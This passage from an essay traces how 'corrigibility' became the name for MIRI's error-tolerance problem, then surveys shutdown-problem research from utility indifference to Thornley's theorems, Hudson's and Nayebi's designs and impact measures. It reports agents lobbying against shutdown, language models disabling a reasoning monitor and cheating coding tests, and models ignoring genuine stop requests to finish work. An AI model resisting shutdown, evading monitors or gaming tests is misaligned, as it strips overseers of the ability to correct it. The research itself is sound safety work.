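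The label also saw some use outside MIRI. In 2017 the head of technical AI safety research at the Open Philanthropy Project, which funded MIRI, described work at a Berkeley research centre as "error-tolerance (particularly corrigibility)". The parenthesis suggests that he thought "corrigibility" was the more informative term.

### How "corrigibility" came to mean more

MIRI's own reading list used "error-tolerant" for the requirement and "corrigibility" for the research. In the version of *A Guide to MIRI's Research* that the institute kept on its website, Soares opens with the agenda's three challenges and requires designs to be "error-tolerant". The 2014 posting had a different opening, but the website version's section for people who wanted to work on the problem was still called "Corrigibility" and still included reduced impact.

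Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and Patrick LaVictoire of MIRI also used the word in the title of a MIRI grant proposal, *Corrigibility in AI systems*. They asked for $200,000 over two years and set their first milestone for summer 2016. They planned to model agents that are part of their environment, prove when such agents can be corrigible, and write software templates to demonstrate the results.

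Russell and LaVictoire called an agent corrigible if it has no incentives to manipulate, resist or deceive its operators, and credited the definition to Soares and colleagues. The original wording was slightly different, describing an agent that cooperates with correction *despite* the default incentives to resist. It therefore defined corrigibility by the agent's behaviour, while Russell and LaVictoire's definition is about the incentives behind that behaviour.

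Russell and LaVictoire also applied the word "corrigibility" to a wider range of mistakes, such as an operator entering the wrong goal, or entering "cure cancer" and finding that the system starts kidnapping test subjects. Soares and Fallenstein had used the kidnapping example to introduce value specification, while Russell and LaVictoire used it to explain why a system must be corrigible.

Russell and LaVictoire's most unusual example involves no obvious mistake. A robot that has learned the goal of relieving human suffering leaves for a distant country in a humanitarian crisis instead of obeying its operators' command. They thought this laudable in one sense and "surely not corrigible" in another. They also wanted such a robot to confirm that a command came from its authorized operator and that nobody was coercing the operator into giving it. Corrigibility here includes obedience to ordinary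 commands, which goes beyond tolerating errors in a design.

Armstrong, who co-wrote the original paper, once used "corrigibility" more narrowly in a post, to mean the technique of adding compensatory terms to a utility function. A MIRI researcher replied that the institute called this technique "utility indifference" and used "corrigibility" for the broad, vague problem the technique was meant to solve.

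The researcher compared the situation to people working towards probability theory before anyone had found it. They might call the whole subject "managing uncertainty" and give names such as "fuzzy logic" to particular attempts. "Corrigibility", like "managing uncertainty", was meant to name the general problem, in this case getting a system to reason without incentives to deceive, as if it were still under construction and potentially dangerous. Armstrong said he should probably adopt this usage, since it was more prevalent. By this account the word covered nearly everything that Soares and Fallenstein had wanted from error-tolerant design, except containment and low impact.

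The label's breadth caused confusion. When Holtman wrote his 2019 paper on a safety layer for utility maximizers, he assumed readers would take "corrigibility" to mean the formal requirements in the original paper. Later that year he found that people's meanings were "basically all over the place". Some meant a shutdown button, and others meant an agent that learns its users' preferences. He tried to avoid the word in his later technical papers.

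### The last uses and what came next

The term "error-tolerant" was still on MIRI's website in June 2022, in the introduction to Soares's guide. This is weak evidence of current usage, because MIRI added a note that month describing the guide as only lightly updated since 2015.

An earlier note, from March 2019, directed newcomers to "Embedded Agency", a 2018 series by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of MIRI. The series kept the name "corrigibility" but placed it under "robust delegation", the problem of how an agent can create a more intelligent successor that will still serve its goals. Robust delegation includes part of what the 2014 agenda called error tolerance, but it is not a new name for it. It also includes value learning and the question of how to reason about smarter successors, which the agenda had assigned to its other two areas.

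MIRI has continued to use the name "corrigibility". In a 2025 account of its history, it described its 2014 proposal as an attempt to make highly capable AIs "corrigible". In an interview with Wilbin recorded in October 2025, the MIRI researcher Max Harms discussed his proposal, "Corrigibility as a Singular Target". Harms treats corrigibility as a candidate for the only goal an AI should have, whereas the 2014 agenda included it as one of three problems in one of three areas.

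### Possible reasons for the change

No known source explains why MIRI stopped using "error tolerance". The documents make some explanations more plausible than others, but all of them are inferences.

One explanation is that researchers had more to cite under the name "corrigibility". The agenda's web page, MIRI's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, lists supporting papers that motivate each topic, and the one for error tolerance is "Corrigibility". That paper contains a definition, a toy problem and a theorem. The broader label, "error-tolerant agent design", had about a page of the agenda and no paper of its own.

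The area also split into separate topics. After 2016, researchers interested in side effects could work on impact measures and those interested in shutdown could work on instrumental incentives, so neither group needed a word for what the two subjects had in common. MIRI's decision to put error tolerance and value learning under one heading probably made the label even less distinct.

A third possibility is that the label depended on the agendas that used it. It mainly served to divide up a research programme, and by 2019 MIRI was recommending newer material that divided the subject differently.

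The paper's head start helps explain why the name "corrigibility" survived, since it was a working heading before "error-tolerant agent design" appeared in print. The head start doesn't explain when the wider label fell out of use, because MIRI still used both names in late 2017. MIRI's change of direction around 2018 fits that timing better.

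## How far have the three problems been solved?

Since 2015, researchers have designed agents that provably meet most or all of the requirements for a shutdown button, and have trained small models to interfere less with their own shutdown. Each result rests on assumptions that may fail for the highly capable agents the agenda was about. Researchers also now have workable measures of low impact, but these depend on what their designers choose to measure.

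### Utility indifference

Holtman built his safety layer on Armstrong's idea of compensating the agent, and tested it in a simulated car factory. The agent running the factory earns 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric one. Once people press a button to stop petrol production, each petrol car earns −2. The agent can build ten cars per time step, or build nine petrol cars and use the spare capacity to lobby the public about when to press. Suppose one round of lobbying delays the press by one step. The agent then lobbies, because it gives up one petrol car, worth 2, for an extra step of petrol production, worth 20, when electric cars would have earned it only 10.

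The lobbying stops if electric cars earn exactly 2 after the press, but at 2.5 the agent lobbies for an earlier press. This is the fixed-payoff problem from the "Corrigibility" paper again. Holtman followed Armstrong in making the agent calculate the balancing amount itself when the press comes. He proved that this agent meets all five of the 2015 requirements, including the one about successors, which the earlier formula had failed.

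The proof covers what Holtman called non-hostile universes. In a hostile one, an outside force may be strong enough to break the safety layer. His simulated agent also predicts its world perfectly, so the simulations don't show how well the layer would work in an agent that has to learn. The most important objection comes from Holtman himself, who described in a later paper an agent that provably meets every one of these requirements and is still less corrigible than people would ideally like. The construction solves the shutdown problem as Soares and colleagues stated it, which is narrower than corrigibility.

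### Three theorems about the button

The early theorems dealt only with agents that maximize expected utility, which left open whether other kinds of agent would avoid the problem. In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley (2024) proved three more general results about an agent that can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one.

The first theorem states that an agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers the button unpressed, and to cause one if it prefers the button pressed. Most of the theorem's six conditions are ordinary rules of consistency, such as preferring a higher chance of the better outcome. The agent must also think at least one step ahead, and must not care, apart from the consequences, whether it has tampered with the button.

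An agent with no preference about the button would be safe, but the second theorem shows that such agents are rare. It assumes complete preferences, meaning that for any two options the agent either prefers one or is indifferent. Suppose an agent's job is to discover facts, and it can find between zero and five of them before either an early or a late shutdown. There are then 36 ways to pair an early outcome with a late one. If the agent is indifferent between three facts early and two facts late, it must prefer three facts late to three facts early. It can therefore be indifferent between each early outcome and at most one late outcome, so it has a preference in at least 30 of the 36 pairs.

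According to the third theorem, the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up to control the shutdown button. For example, an agent that would rather find 101 facts in the second time step than 50 in the first will give up those 50 to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from finding the 101. Thornley found the result worrying because an impatient agent isn't much use.

Thornley considered training agents to dislike tampering, but this has the same gaps as the penalties that Soares and colleagues rejected, and a large enough gain could outweigh the dislike. Utility indifference avoids the theorems in a different way, by making the agent's preference between two options depend on what else is available. Thornley saw some promise in that but noted the failures Soares and colleagues had found. He then explored agents with incomplete preferences.

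### Training agents to ignore the length of their lives

Thornley's proposal is to train an agent that has preferences only between courses of events in which shutdown comes at the same time. Such an agent prefers five facts to four if shutdown comes equally early in both cases. It has no preference between any early shutdown and any late one, and picks between them at random. Given some further conditions, this implies that the agent never gives anything up to change the odds of an early or late shutdown.

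Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, a team that includes Thornley, trained agents this way in small grids containing coins. In one grid, an agent can collect a coin worth 2 before shutdown, or press a button that delays shutdown by one step and collect a coin worth 4. The reward counts each coin as a fraction of the most the agent could have collected in a run of that length, so either coin earns 1. The reward function then multiplies this by

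λ^(a − (i − 1)/k)

where *i* is the number of the current run, *k* is the number of possible lengths, *a* is how often the agent has already chosen this length, and λ is a constant, here 0.9. Suppose the agent chose the long run both times so far. A third long run multiplies its reward by 0.9, while a short one multiplies it by about 1.11. Because the agent can't remember its earlier choices, it can't simply alternate, and its best policy is to choose the length at random.

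A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* adds a harder test for two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models were trained only on choices whose outcomes were certain, and the test introduced probabilities. In one example, a model drafting a mayor's speech has a 60% chance of an early shutdown, with a score of 4, and a 40% chance of a late one, with a score of 9. It can cut the chance of early shutdown to 30%, but doing so lowers both scores by one point. The expected score would rise from 6 to 6.5, so an agent maximizing expected score would interfere. An agent of the kind Thornley wants would not, because it would score one point less whether shutdown came early or late. Training cut Qwen's average probability of interfering from 0.62 to 0.30, and Llama's from 0.42 to 0.23. The models partly generalized to a kind of choice they hadn't been trained on, but the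 test only had them pick from a list of written options.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) objected that neutral agents collect less than ordinary ones. In the grid with two coins, an ordinary agent always delays shutdown and collects 4, while a neutral one delays it half the time and averages 3. If the second coin were worth 100, the neutral agent would average 51 instead of 100. Cullen and colleagues knew that their measure of usefulness leaves this loss out. They accepted the loss because an agent that always picked the longer run would have a preference about shutdown, which they were trying to remove.

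Hudson (2025) also objected, in *Corrigibility Transformation*, that such agents treat a very small chance of surviving a shutdown command as if it were certain. They rank options by adding up the results for each possible length, without weighting them by how likely each length is. Suppose an agent gains 2 points from an action if it survives the command and loses 1 point if it doesn't. It will take the action even if its chance of survival is one in a million. Armstrong's AI had much the same flaw, since it acted as if the signal to the explosives would always fail.

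### A free right to refuse

Hudson's own construction applies to changes of goal as well as shutdown. His example is an agent walking to a target across a tile that may trigger a shutdown request. A button off the direct path disables such requests. If its makers forbid it to refuse requests, the agent makes a detour to the button. If they reward it for accepting, it hangs around the tile to trigger more. Hudson changes the agent's goal in three steps:

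1. The agent gains a free option to refuse any correction, so it no longer has a reason to pay for other ways of blocking one.
2. It earns its whole reward for an action at the moment of choosing it. The reward equals the future value that the action would have under the original goal if the agent refused all corrections.
3. It earns the same reward if it accepts corrections, plus a small bonus.

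Suppose, for illustration, that the direct path is worth 10 if the agent refuses requests and 5 if it accepts them, and that the detour is worth 9. Under the original goal, the agent does best by walking straight ahead and refusing. After the change, the direct path is worth 10 with refusal and 10.1 with acceptance, while the detour is worth 9 with refusal and 9.1 with acceptance, so the agent walks straight ahead and accepts any request that comes.

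Hudson proved that this works for any goal that doesn't include its own preservation as an end in itself, and that until the first request arrives, the agent serves the original goal as well as it did before. No other corrigible goal does better. The proof assumes that the world responds to the agent's actions and not to its goal. Disabling the channel for corrections must also set the agent back at least a little, or it would have no reason to leave the channel alone.

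Corrigibility here means accepting changes sent through designated channels. It doesn't require an agent to report a broken channel, which was on the 2015 list. Preventing the agent from creating incorrigible successors takes an extra penalty, and Hudson assumes that the designers know which actions would create them. The problem in the construction-site example also remains. Because the reward is calculated as if the agent refused every correction, the agent has no reason to prepare for a safe shutdown unless its original goal supplies one. Hudson relies on that goal, which the designers may have got wrong.

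Hudson also tested the idea on three language models, using coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating on the tests. The models knew that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it caught them planning to cheat. When he told them to pass the tests and mentioned that they could disable the monitor, they disabled it 73% of the time. When he described the transformed goal to them instead, they disabled it 1% of the time and almost stopped trying to disguise their reasoning. They still cheated in 92% of cases, because making a bad goal corrigible doesn't make it good, but lets people discover the problem and fix it. The experiment changed only the models' instructions, so it doesn't show whether training would instill the same goal.

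### Ranking obedience above the task

Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, a paper for a January 2026 workshop, took a different route. He first proved that no single reward function can meet all five requirements across a class of environments with three features: a shutdown option worth nothing, a way for the agent to rewrite its own reward, and disasters that the reward function mistakenly scores as good. His agent therefore has five separate utilities, in order of priority:

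1. **Deference:** +1 for waiting for a human's approval before acting, −1 for acting without it or switching itself off.
2. **Access to the switch:** a penalty for changing the chance that the off switch works.
3. **Truthfulness:** +1 if everything it tells people is true, −1 otherwise.
4. **Low impact:** a penalty for changing what remains possible afterwards.
5. **The task:** ordinary usefulness, within fixed limits.

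The agent adds these utilities up, using weights that prevent the task from ever outweighing the rest. With weights of 14, 7, 6, 5 and 1, the task is worth between −1 and 1. If the agent acts without approval instead of waiting, it loses 28 on the utility weighted 14. The most it could gain on the other four together is 7 + 12 + 5 + 2 = 26, so it always waits.

Nayebi proved that in a single-round game, the best policy meets every requirement except the one about successors, which doesn't arise there. A second theorem extends the result to games with many rounds, for an agent that copies its five utilities into any agent it creates. It also gives an upper bound on the probability of a violation when the agent has learned the utilities imperfectly.

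The second theorem holds only if each safety margin exceeds 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where M is the sum of the weights, with the task's weight multiplied by its largest possible value, and γ is how much the agent values a reward one round away compared with the same reward now. The margin for low impact can't be larger than that utility's own weight, which is less than a quarter of M because the three weights above it are all larger. So γ must be below 1/9, which means the guarantee covers only agents that care less than a ninth as much about the next round as about the present one. Such impatient agents would be of limited use, for the reason given in Thornley's third theorem.

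Nayebi ran no experiments and said that the results are not a ready-made solution for current language models. Corrigibility by itself doesn't make his agent beneficial. That also requires an overseer who switches the agent off whenever its action would do worse than shutdown. If an attacker rewrites the agent, no general procedure can decide whether the altered version will ever misbehave, although an auditor can check a limited number of steps efficiently.

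*The Law of Stop* (2026) notes that another ranked design, by Alessio Benavoli and colleagues, works in practice only if the systems around the agent can cope when it moves to a safe state. For example, a power station's controller might obey a shutdown command perfectly and still cause a blackout.

Ranked designs keep the agent's other goals and rely on those goals staying lower in the ranking. Harms's proposal would remove the competition between goals by making corrigibility the only one. The AI would do other work because its operators wanted it done. The proposal would then depend entirely on defining corrigibility correctly. According to *The Law of Stop*, Vincent Conitzer's *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) instead gives the agent the primary goal of being switched off. This drops the requirement that an agent have no reason to cause its shutdown button to be pressed,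 so the designers would have to make useful work the easiest way for the agent to get switched off.

### Is resistance really the default?

All of these designs are meant to counter an incentive that Thorstad thinks their authors have not shown to exist. He accepts that staying switched on helps with many individual goals, but argues that an agent may have several goals, including respect for what people want, and that these can outweigh the advantage of survival. This objection matters most for the worst cases, because a catastrophe would also frustrate many of an agent's possible goals.

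Thorstad replies to Thornley by distinguishing what an agent wants in general from what it wants once somebody has asked it to stop. His dog would like to eat something disgusting off the ground, but drops it when told to. A shutdown request likewise gives an AI new evidence that carrying on may be dangerous, and an agent that cares about people's wishes will not regard obeying and disobeying as equally good. Thornley's first theorem assumes that the agent is indifferent to tampering as such, so it doesn't describe an agent like this.

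Thorstad is right that the theorems don't show how often real agents will meet their conditions. But his agent obeys because it already cares about human wishes and understands them well enough. Error-tolerant design was supposed to work when an agent's makers had failed to give it such goals. He answers that an agent can fall short of doing everything people want without being so indifferent that it causes a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. So the disagreement is about how badly wrong an agent's goals are likely to be, which none of the theorems covers.

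### Domesticity

In 2012 Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom discussed how to control an oracle, which Bostrom later used as his main example of domesticity. Armstrong returned to low impact in a 2017 paper with Benjamin Levinstein. By then researchers working on impact measures were looking for a penalty that a learning system could calculate.

Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed an impact measure in 2018 based on which states of the world the agent can still reach. Alexander Turner and colleagues generalized it in 2020 as Attainable Utility Preservation. Their method gives the agent auxiliary goals that it isn't trying to achieve, and penalizes any action that, compared with doing nothing, changes how well it could achieve them. For example, the method penalizes smashing a vase if any of the auxiliary goals need the vase.

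Nayebi's fourth utility adapts this to an agent that can't see the whole state of the world:

penalty = (1/k) × Σ |E[uᵢ | inaction] − E[uᵢ | action]|

Here u₁ to uₖ are the auxiliary measures. Suppose there are two, one for whether the off switch works and one for whether the power supply is intact. If the agent expects values of 0.9 and 1 from doing nothing, and 0.5 and 1 from acting, the penalty for acting is (0.4 + 0)/2 = 0.2. The formula would also penalize an action that made the switch more reliable, because it counts changes in both directions.

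Penalizing only changes in the auxiliary measures deals with two of the agenda's puzzles. The agent may think and use its memory chips, because those physical changes don't affect the measures. It also doesn't have to trace every cancelled flight that might follow from an answer on a screen. However, any effect the measures miss goes unpenalized. Nayebi's examples cover the off switch, the power supply and the agent's values, though his proofs don't depend on which measures are chosen. An agent with only those measures could transform a city with its overseer's approval and incur no penalty. The measures protect people's ability to stop the agent, but the agenda's goal was an agent with little effect on the world. The baseline also needs care, because someone has to estimate what would have happened if the agent had done nothing.

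Low impact now plays a supporting role in work on corrigibility. Hudson recommends combining his transformation with cautious, low-impact behavior, because an agent that accepts every correction may still do serious damage before anyone corrects it, or accidentally block its own shutdown.

### Current systems

Developers now ask for some of this behavior directly. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution asks its Claude models not to undermine appropriate human oversight. Models usually comply, but not always. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted requests to stop into recorded coding sessions and gave seven current models a way to check that each request came from their operator. The models failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of tests, depending on the set of tasks. Some continued after confirming that the request was genuine, explaining that they had work to finish.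 When one model had no way to check, its failure rate on one set of tasks rose from 11.7% to 47.5%. Some apparent resistance may therefore be doubt about who is asking. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring, and said that this might be benign over-persistence.

An agent that ignores a request in order to finish its task fits the agenda's argument. But a model's stated reason may not be its real one, and a true maximizer with an unfinished task would resist far more often than these models do. The agenda's more serious prediction was that an agent would deceive its makers or keep them from wanting to correct it. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent that manipulated its operator into never requesting shutdown would get a perfect score on their test. They also tested only goals given in the models' instructions, so the results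 provide little evidence about unintended goals that a model might have picked up in training.
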